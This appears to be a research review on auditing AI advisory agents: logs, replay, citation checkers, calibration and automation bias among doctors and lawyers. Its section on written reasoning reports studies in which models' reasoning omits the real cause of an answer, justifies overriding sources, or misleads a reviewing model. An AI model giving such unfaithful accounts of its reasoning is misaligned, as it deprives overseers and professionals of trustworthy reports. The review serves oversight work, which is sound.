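| The tools, their order, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These scores can't fall below 33%, because when all three runs differ, any one of them counts as the most common. The figures in the last row are therefore quite low. Even when all three decisions agreed, the steps differed about two-thirds of the time. Some of the differences are harmless, such as a reworded explanation to a colleague. But getting the same recommendation from a rerun doesn't show that the agent originally reached it in the same way.

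A few matching reruns are also weak evidence that an agent is consistent. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. With eight runs, the probability falls to 43%.

### Playing back stored responses

Some systems avoid these problems by storing all responses from the model and the tools and playing them back. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that labels each response with a hash of the request that produced it. During a replay, the system looks up the hash and returns the stored response instead of calling the model again, so the replay works even if the model would now respond differently or is no longer available.

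*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out what this requires. The task, code and settings must stay the same, and the software around the model must always act the same way on the same information. The log must contain every model response, tool result and outside input that affected the run, as well as the order in which the software scheduled the work. The system must also check that each stored response belongs to the request it is answering.

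These conditions are hard to meet in practice. NovaFabric replayed ten scenarios without calling a live model, but only two of ten tasks that used tools ran to the end, because it didn't yet play back the tools' responses.

Playback can show that the recorded responses lead to the recorded answer. If record 6 of the hospital log contained a different date from the one in the answer, playback would reveal the mismatch. But it can't show why the model wrote those responses, because the model doesn't run during playback.

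### Why written reasoning is not a record of the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can store that text. The text is also model output, and it can describe the cause of the answer correctly, partly or not at all. Wang and colleagues treat it as the agent's own report. In the hospital run, the reasoning might include the claim that the practice guide "adds nothing to the statute", which looks like the explanation the lawyer wants but may not describe what caused the answer.

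Researchers test such reports by changing something in the prompt and observing both the reasoning and the answer. In a typical failure described in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer, but the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. The reasoning can also mislead about timing, since models often keep writing it out long after they have settled on an answer, according to earlier research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which the reasoning leaves out important parts of the decision even without a planted hint.

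*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) studied a problem closer to advisory work, in which three models had to stay faithful to sources that their training might lead them to reject. In 65% of cases, the reasoning of a Claude Sonnet model included a justification for overriding the source, such as that it was misinformation. When GPT-4o failed, its reasoning usually covered the structure of the document and gave no sign that the answer would depart from it. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned faithfully in 81% of cases.

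GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. The difference between the two models' failures is more informative. Someone reading the Claude model's reasoning could at least see that it had rejected the source, though the rejection might sound responsible, while GPT-4o's reasoning would show no sign of a problem.

An agent's written reasoning can also affect the reviewer's decision. In a small test by Khatchadourian, a model had to decide whether a banking agent could approve an expired referral offer. It wrongly allowed this in 18 of 20 attempts when it could read the agent's reasoning, but in only 1 of 20 when it couldn't. Removing the reasoning also shortened the input, which may explain part of the difference. A different reviewing model blocked the offer every time.

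Written reasoning is still useful. OpenAI has found its models' reasoning generally easy to interpret and monitor, but has warned that this could change. A sentence in the reasoning such as "the period is three years" gives an investigator a good place to start. The investigator must then check it against the searches and documents, or rerun the agent with one thing changed.

### What a log settles in a dispute

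In the hospital case, a complete log with a chain value lodged outside the company would answer some of the lawyer's questions and leave others open:

| Question | Does the log settle it? |
|---|---|
| Which model and instructions produced the advice? | Yes |
| Did the search return the notice rule? | Yes, if the log kept the full text |
| Did the rule reach the agent's notes? | Yes |
| Who approved the advice, and when? | Yes, but not how carefully they read it |
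| Has anyone changed the log? | Yes, for changes made after the chain value left the company |
| Did the agent do anything that the log doesn't show? | No, although a separate record may reveal it |
| Would the answer have included the deadline if the note had mentioned the rule? | No, but reruns can give an estimate |
| Why did the model leave the rule out of its note? | No |
| Does the statute support the two-year period? | No, but the log preserves the text for someone to read |
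| Was the advice right? | No |

The omission from the note matters little if it didn't change the answer. To estimate its effect, an investigator could replay the log up to record 5, add the notice rule to the note, and let the model complete the run 20 times, then do the same with the original note. If the notice deadline appeared in 17 answers with the rule and in none without it, the omission very probably made a difference. This test requires the same model, so the investigator would have to run it before the provider retires that model.

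A log is most useful when the mistake is factual. In the Spanish study of stock scores, a log would show at once that the model had opened the wrong company's accounts. It would be much less useful to a client who complains that putting 60% in stocks was too risky. The log could show which answers the client gave and whether the agent asked about a change, but deciding whether the allocation was wrong requires a judgement about suitability.

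### Privacy and privilege

Logs are useful because they record the full text of a run, but this also makes them dangerous to keep. The hospital log would contain the client's name, her operation, the scan and the lawyer's thoughts about the case. An investment agent's log might contain a client's entire finances. Wang and colleagues add that logs can contain passwords and confidential documents, and recommend that companies collect less, limit access and set dates for deletion. However, collecting less also leaves auditors with less to check.

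Detailed logs can also put attorney–client privilege at risk. This privilege generally protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client about legal advice, but the client can lose it if someone discloses those communications to outsiders. A detailed log copies them, often onto the computers of the company that provides the agent. If a law firm gives the log to an outside auditor to prove what went wrong, opposing lawyers may be able to argue that they should see it too.

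Storing hashes instead of text reduces the risk of exposing personal data but doesn't remove it. Nobody can read a long document from its hash, but if the entry is short, such as a date of birth or the name of a disease, an outsider can hash every likely value and look for a match. Sharif acknowledges in the draft that hashed records may still contain personal data.

Deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps its time, its original hash and the reason for the deletion. An auditor can then still check the rest of the chain and see that a record is missing. But a company could also use a tombstone to remove an embarrassing record, and the auditor would have only the company's stated reason by which to judge the deletion.

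Companies also delete whole logs when they no longer have to keep them. Sharif recommends keeping the logs of high-risk systems for at least 12 months after a session ends, and those of other systems for at least six. The hospital run took place on 1 December 2026, and the county didn't reply until mid-December 2027, so a developer that kept its logs for exactly 12 months would have deleted the run's log by then.

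## Automatic checks on advice before it reaches a person

An automatic check runs before the user sees the advice, so it can stop a bad recommendation or send it back to the agent, whereas a log helps only after someone has noticed a problem. The table shows the main kinds of check and how each would probably treat the advice to file by 15 January 2028, which omitted the deadline for notifying the county.

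| Check | How it works | Likely result for the hospital advice |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | Software looks for each cited source in a database | Pass, because the statute and the ruling exist |
| Claim check | A model compares each claim with the source cited for it | Pass, because both sources support their claims |
| Comparison | Several models answer the question or judge the answer, and software looks for disagreement | A warning, if at least one model mentions the notice rule |
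| Confidence score | The system estimates the probability that the answer is right and withholds it if the estimate is too low | Depends on whether the score reflects the gap in the research |

### Whether the source exists

Looking up citations in a database takes little computation and needs no language model, but the result depends heavily on the database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* demonstrates this with 400 answers that four language models gave to questions about Ukrainian law. Software checked whether each statute article they cited appeared in a database of articles that Ukrainian courts had cited. An early version of the database, built from about 467,000 court citations, lacked an average of 15% to 21% of the articles in a model's answers, depending on the model. A later version, built from 331 million, lacked only 0.1% to 1.1%.

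The answers were the same both times. The paper's first version treated articles missing from the small database as hallucinations. The author then checked 54 citations from another legal tool that the small database had flagged, and all 54 articles were real. One of that tool's answers cited the six consecutive customs code articles on customs offences, and the small database contained none of them.

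A check against the large database flagged only four different citations. Two were invented, such as Article 393 of a housing code that ends at Article 193. One was a real article that no decision in the database had cited. The fourth remained unclassified and may be a repealed article. A lookup can't distinguish between invented provisions, repealed provisions and gaps in the database, although a lawyer would need to respond differently to each.

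### Whether the source supports the claim

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested how well models check claims, using PARCEL, a set of 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitate the explanations lawyers put in brackets after a citation. A quarter describe the decision accurately, half contradict it, and a quarter have no basis in it. Seven models read each decision in full and sorted the claims into these categories.

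The models were right on 81% to 97% of the claims. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims with no basis in the decision. Baseless claims are harder to catch because there is no conflicting sentence to find, as there usually is with a contradiction. Llama 3.3 70B accepted almost half of the baseless claims. Gemini 3 Flash accepted under 4%, but Demir and Canbaz had used it to build the test, which may have helped it.

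The models sometimes relied on their own legal knowledge instead of the decision. One claim was that an appeal concerned leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. The decision gave only the number of the traffic law, but models often marked the claim as supported, presumably using their knowledge of what that law prohibits. The claim was true, but relying on outside knowledge in this way could also let through a false claim that sounds familiar.

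### Catching bad citations in legal briefs

In PARCEL, the models received the right decision along with the claim. Liu and colleagues built a harder test, LePhantomCite, in which the checker also has to find the decision. It contains 1,300 short passages with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are bad. The researchers took 1,000 of the passages from appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed and inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a court decided, and the researchers checked these statements by hand.

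The checkers were agents that could search the web and CourtListener. One used GPT-5 and kept a running list of the citations it had confirmed. The other was Claude Code, a commercial agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how many errors of each type they found.

| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and numbers belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
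| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| The quotation is altered | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The content of the decision is misstated | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Page references were the hardest, partly because the official page numbers often come from commercial publishers. About 20% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text, which a better model would not fix. GPT-5 also ran out of its 30 permitted steps on about 30% of the passages.

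Three measures summarise a checker's performance. Recall is the share of bad citations that it flags. Precision is the share of its warnings that are right. (The section on citations used the same two words to describe an answer's citations, but here they describe the checker.) F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The GPT-5 agent had a recall of 84.4%, a precision of 40.8% and an F1 of 55.0%. Claude Code found fewer errors, with a recall of 62.8%, but had a higher precision of 76.1% and a higher F1 of 68.8%. F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, which may not suit a lawyer. Checking a false alarm takes a few minutes, but missing a fabrication may lead to a penalty from the court, so some lawyers might reasonably prefer the GPT-5 agent despite its lower F1.

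### When bad citations are rare

About one citation in four in LePhantomCite is bad. In a document where bad citations are rarer, a larger share of the warnings will be false. To estimate how much larger, we need the false-alarm rate, the share of good citations that the checker flags. Liu and colleagues report this only for a subset of citations, but their other figures imply an overall rate.

With a recall of 84.4%, the GPT-5 agent would correctly flag about 934 of the 1,107 bad citations. Only 40.8% of its warnings are correct, so it would raise about 2,290 in total, including about 1,356 false ones. It would therefore wrongly flag about 40% of the 3,392 good citations. The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 6.4% for Claude Code.

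Now suppose that 2% of citations are bad, which is within the range of rates at which recent ChatGPT models invented cases. Among 1,000 citations, 20 are bad and 980 are good:

| Checker | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | 17 | 392 | 4% |
| Claude Code | 13 | 63 | 17% |

A lawyer would have to investigate about 24 of the GPT-5 agent's warnings to find one real error, and about six of Claude Code's.

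This calculation assumes that each warning concerns a different citation, but one citation can trigger several warnings, so 40% may be too high. The GPT-5 agent's false-alarm rate was 25% on 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. Even at that rate, only about 6% of its warnings would be right. For half of them to be right, the rate would have to be about 1.7%.

### Comparing several models

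Different models often make different mistakes. Only eight of PARCEL's 3,396 claims misled all seven models, so Demir and Canbaz suggest that a majority vote could reduce errors. But the majority was right on about 95% of the claims, slightly fewer than Gemini 3 Flash got right alone. A vote helps most when nobody knows in advance which model is best.

A stricter system could accept a claim only if every model accepts it. That would stop nearly all the bad claims in PARCEL but also reject many good ones, since Llama alone rejected about 11% of the supported claims.

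### Why a checker may repeat the adviser's mistake

Comparing models' answers catches an error only if the models don't all make it. Two models trained on similar texts may both associate medical negligence with a two-year limit and overlook the rule for counties. If one advises and the other checks, the second will probably approve the advice despite the omission.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models check their own work. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images and then judged their answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Each model was also more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, after the researchers adjusted for how generally lenient each model was.

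Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much. When the first answer was wrong, the new one matched it or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, they corrected at most 5.9% of the wrong answers on any of the five question sets.

The earlier calculation for a ten-step run assumed a check that catches 80% of errors, which raised the share of clean runs from 82% to 96%. A check that misses 71% of errors would raise that share only to about 87%. Small image models are a poor guide to how often the best text models miss their own errors, but the calculation shows how much a check's benefit depends on its independence.

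A model from another company may still make the same errors as the model it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automatic judge tended to make the same errors, and cites earlier work that found shared errors across companies. However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on average when they checked research reports. Some models were too strict and others too lenient. A second model can therefore add useful information, but its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent expert's.

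A more specific question can also make the check more independent. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible difference between its answer and an alternative, then look for that feature in the image without being shown which answer it had given. This reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged without relying on the first answer. In the hospital case, a checker could similarly be asked whether the defendant is a public body and whether the answer gives a notice deadline, instead of whether the advice seems right.

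### Which rules can software check?

Ordinary code can settle some questions without sharing a language model's mistakes. If a financial firm must disclose important conflicts of interest within three business days, code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is important takes judgement. Someone has to sort the rules into those that code can check and those that need judgement, and an agent subject to thousands of rules may have to rely on a model to sort them.

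*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can reliably identify which conditions code can settle. Four models classified 832 conditions taken from rules and other instructions. They agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases but disagreed widely on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates American brokers. GPT-4o classified 41 of these as conditions that code could settle, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way.

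When the models assessed 73 conditions that governed a working credit agent, they again too often classified matters of judgement as ones that code could settle. One condition barred the agent from recording a customer's consent unless the customer had explicitly given it. The agent itself fills in the database field for consent, so checking that field with code would confirm only that the agent had recorded consent.

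When all four models agreed that code was enough to settle a condition, they were right about 97% of the time on the regulations but only 83% of the time on the credit agent's rules. Rhodes then had a model write the checks and kept those whose results matched another model's judgement. This selected for agreement with the second model, but did not reliably identify conditions that code could settle.

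A language model produced most of the labels treated as correct for the regulations, and the credit agent's rules are a small sample. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are also old. However, a newer reasoning model did worse on the credit agent's rules, wrongly assigning 92% of the matters of judgement to code. When a system wrongly assigns a condition to code, no person or more careful model sees it, so the mistake is likely to go unnoticed.

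### Confidence scores and withheld answers

An agent can also withhold an answer, which is sensible if a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. Suppose a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as making a doctor research the question without help. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected harm is 10(1 − p) from giving it and 1 from withholding it. The agent should answer only if p is above 0.9.

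This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 answers given with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. If only 70 are correct, each answer has an expected loss of 3, compared with 1 for withholding it.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models 500 multiple-choice medical questions and had them state their confidence. GPT-5 answered 82% to 84% correctly and was slightly underconfident, while the older GPT-4o was overconfident. Warning the models that clinical details might be missing had almost no effect on their accuracy.

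The researchers then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models still confidently chose a wrong option. The test is somewhat artificial, because the facts in the question had not changed. A model that knew the right answer but didn't find it among the options could reasonably object that the information was sufficient.

Giving models an explicit option to decline can make them more cautious. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), most models became less certain about medical questions when they had that option. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained models to give better confidence scores for questions about medical images. Withholding low-confidence answers then resulted in fewer wrong recommendations than the other methods it tested, but it also left some patients without an answer.

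Agents can be very overconfident about longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini agent reviewing finished work predicted success 77% of the time, but the true rate was 22%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs tended to give the best calibration, but it remained overconfident.

A system that gives investment advice can calibrate its confidence in the figures it takes from company filings by tracking how often they are right. It can't do this for a recommendation to hold 60% in stocks, because there is no agreed correct allocation to compare it with.

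### Checking a diagnosis against guidelines

A confidence score may be more reliable if it is based on an outside source rather than the model's rating of its own work. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) presents GLEAN, a method that compares each step of a diagnosis with medical guidelines. For example, GLEAN could lower the score of an agent that reached a diagnosis without the examination the guideline calls for.

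Suppose an agent diagnoses diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel. GLEAN retrieves guidelines for that illness. At each step t, a language model estimates the probability sₜ that the agent's action and the new findings fit a guideline. GLEAN converts this into log-odds, which are positive above 0.5 and negative below it, and adds them up over the T steps of the run:

S = Σ βᵀ⁻ᵗ log(sₜ / (1 − sₜ))

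The discount β is 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the next one. Suppose the patient's history fits the guideline (0.8), the physical examination does not (0.3), and the scan does (0.9). The log-odds are 1.39, −0.85 and 2.20, and their weighted total is 0.25 × 1.39 − 0.5 × 0.85 + 2.20, or about 2.12. The scan outweighs the examination because it is strong evidence and came last.

GLEAN uses 100 runs with known outcomes to convert the total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct. The full version combines scores from three guidelines. If the result is still uncertain, it adds another guideline and checks whether the evidence fits a competing illness equally well.

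The researchers tested GLEAN on hospital records of patients with one of three abdominal illnesses. The table gives the probability that a correct diagnosis scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. These results are for Qwen3-30B, the larger of the two models tested.

| Illness | Model asked directly | Agreement among 16 runs | GLEAN with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
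| Diverticulitis | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Gallbladder inflammation | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Pancreatitis | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

GLEAN's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with 24 to 28 when the researchers asked the model directly for a probability. Using GLEAN to choose the best of 16 runs raised the share of correct diagnoses from 59% to 78%, while choosing the most common answer raised it to 70%. Agreement among runs is less useful when the agent makes the same mistake repeatedly.

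The same model made the diagnoses and scored the steps, so a checker with good outside evidence doesn't always need to be a different model. The content of the guidelines mattered a lot. In a test with the smaller model and one guideline per case, the probability in the table was 0.63 with an empty guideline, 0.76 with a short summary and 0.86 with the full text.

GLEAN may do less well outside this test, which covered only three illnesses and measured whether the diagnosis was right, not whether the treatment was safe. The researchers also selected equal numbers of correct and wrong runs, so in a clinic where most diagnoses are right, GLEAN would probably need recalibrating on local cases. It also needs a suitable, up-to-date guideline for each patient.

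Three clinicians reviewed 50 of the runs along with GLEAN's scores and rated its overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. They said the scores helped them see where to look for problems. But the study did not compare their work with and without the scores, so it doesn't show whether the scores helped them catch more errors.

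## How professionals and clients respond to wrong advice

The clinicians who reviewed GLEAN's scores found them useful, but people can find a tool useful and still accept its mistakes. To measure how often this happens, researchers show people a mix of correct and deliberately wrong recommendations, without saying which is which, and record how often they follow each kind.

Appropriate reliance means following most of the right advice and little of the wrong advice, so researchers need to measure how often people follow each. A doctor who follows 95% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones accepts almost all advice, while a doctor who follows 20% and 15% rejects most of it.

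### Why a test needs a group with no advice

People sometimes make the same mistakes as the machine without seeing its advice, so studies need some participants to work on the same kind of cases unaided.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that 13 family doctors in Madrid held with a language model playing the patients. A diagnostic assistant followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. The doctors saw its suggestions in 140 consultations but not in the other 120. The table shows how often the doctor's leading diagnosis matched the assistant's, assuming that a suggestion was right unless the researchers classed it as wrong.

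| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor saw it | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% (73 of 89) | 64% (47 of 73) |
| Wrong | 57% (29 of 51) | 40% (19 of 47) |

When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its advice made the same mistake 57% of the time. Doctors for whom the advice was hidden made the same mistakes 40% of the time, so the assistant probably accounts for only about 17 of those 57 percentage points. Even that is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference ran from −2.7 to 36.8 points.

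The assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which at least one was right rose from 62.3% to 74.6% after adjustment. The benefit seemed to come from the hardest cases, and the doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter. However, the researchers defined hard cases as those that the unassisted doctors often got wrong. If those doctors did badly on a case by chance, the assistant would seem to help with it even if it made no difference.

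The unassisted doctors could not look anything up, which also favoured the assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, offered half of the physicians error-free recommendations from GPT-4o and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

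Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They considered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians with error-free advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

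These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 23 points, twice the overall gap of 11.6.

The comparison group received error-free advice, and no group worked without advice. The 11.6-point gap therefore combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, in unknown proportions. If physicians working alone would have scored 73% on these cases, the flawed version of the assistant did no harm overall, and the whole gap is due to the benefit of the error-free version. If they would have scored 85%, the error-free version did not improve their scores, and the whole gap is due to the errors.

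The trial also had no untrained physicians, as Sánchez points out, so it doesn't show whether training helped. Wrong advice still affected some of the physicians who had been trained.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the result may show the effect of wrong information from any source, rather than a particular susceptibility to advice from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment that supports their argument. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert, and the advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

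The patient is no better off if the physician would have accepted the same wrong advice from a colleague, but the objection matters for choosing a remedy. If people are generally too ready to accept plausible advice, teaching them how language models fail may not be enough. An agent can also offer advice on every case, whereas most doctors consult a colleague only occasionally.

### Warning physicians about doubtful advice

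Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave six cases to 72 physicians with AI training, along with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families.

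Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial doesn't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light raised the scores, because the same physicians received both.

The traffic light may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If the models shared one of ChatGPT's own mistakes, the physician would see a green light beside wrong advice, which could be worse than no light.

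### How much experience protects people

Several experiments with radiologists suggest that experience helps people resist wrong advice, but the size of the effect varies between studies. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented reports of breast scans. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, which either fitted the case or clearly didn't. Junior trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The rate for senior trainees barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

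The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. A senior trainee who can spot an error that large might still miss a smaller one.

Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

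Neither study included readers without advice, but a small eye-tracking study, also described by Sánchez, did. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The absence of a prompt seems to have made the readers less likely to find these cancers, even though the AI's output contained no false statement about them. Similarly, a lawyer who receives a clear answer that omits a deadline may be less likely to look for one.

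Experiments that plant errors in advice usually make them much more common than they are in everyday use. In the first Qazi trial, half of the cases in the group given flawed advice contained a planted error. Frequent errors may make people more suspicious, in which case these experiments underestimate how readily people accept a rare mistake after dozens of good answers. Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients, so a trial such as the one by Agweyu and colleagues in Nairobi measures the combined effect of the good and bad advice the tool gives.

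### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

A language model's explanation might let a doctor spot a flaw in its reasoning, or it might make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a language model. The others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

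| Format | GPT-4's top diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong top diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

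The result for the list of five diagnoses is the most surprising, because doctors are trained to consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete, so a doctor chooses among the five and stops looking for a sixth. Step-by-step reasoning leads to a single diagnosis, which may make it easier for the doctor to notice that a step doesn't fit.

But part of the difference arose because GPT-4 itself was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The researchers therefore looked separately at the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for those shown the list and 90% for those shown only the diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning had disappeared, but this comparison also excluded the cases in which the format could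 have made the most difference. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4's answer was right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning.

The figures for wrong diagnoses also rest on very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning and on seven when it gave the list, so the two groups of radiologists did not always face the same errors.

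*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which free-form explanations of a model's reasoning made people rely more on wrong recommendations. Explanations that let people compare the recommendation with the evidence could reduce that reliance. An agent that gives a lawyer a deadline, for example, would show the relevant paragraph of the statute next to it instead of a longer argument for the deadline.

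### Where conversations with patients fail

Members of the public can have trouble getting good advice even from a model that can produce the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to act out. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their existing knowledge.

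When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

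In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below 94.9%, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

An even larger loss came after the model replied. In roughly half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer didn't include one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance.

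The models also made mistakes. When two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam-style questions nor simulated patients predicted the failures with real people, so a newer model's higher benchmark score doesn't show that patients would do better with it. All three models are old, though, and newer ones may ask better questions.

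People without medical training may also be unable to tell good answers from bad. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 300 non-experts evaluated answers written by doctors or generated by a language model. They considered the doctors' answers about as valid as AI answers that physicians had judged to be of low accuracy.

### Law students with an AI assistant

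Controlled studies of legal work mostly measure speed and quality, and often use students instead of practising lawyers. There is therefore less evidence on how lawyers respond to wrong advice than on how clinicians do.

Worledge and colleagues worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on default judgments, which a court may grant against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. Their assistant checks debt collection cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued in time. It gives a recommendation on each and highlights the supporting quotation or table in the original file. In a test with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents.

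The task suits an assistant unusually well because the requirements are known in advance and all the evidence is in one file. If the assistant skips a requirement, the gap is visible. A lawyer who asks an agent whether a claim is within the time limit has no such list of requirements. The average gains also cover both right and wrong recommendations, so they don't show how often the students rejected a wrong one.

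*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) studied more open-ended work. In the study, 127 law students completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing to a client (Michigan Law, 2025). They each did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. AI raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. o1-preview deepened the students' analysis, and Vincent AI did not add to the number of hallucinations in their work. These results describe the finished work, so they don't show how often students accepted right suggestions and how often they accepted wrong ones.

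In later work, stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising with AI, according to the summary of *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the American Arbitration Association's interview with Schwarcz. The summary gives fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to AI as possible reasons.

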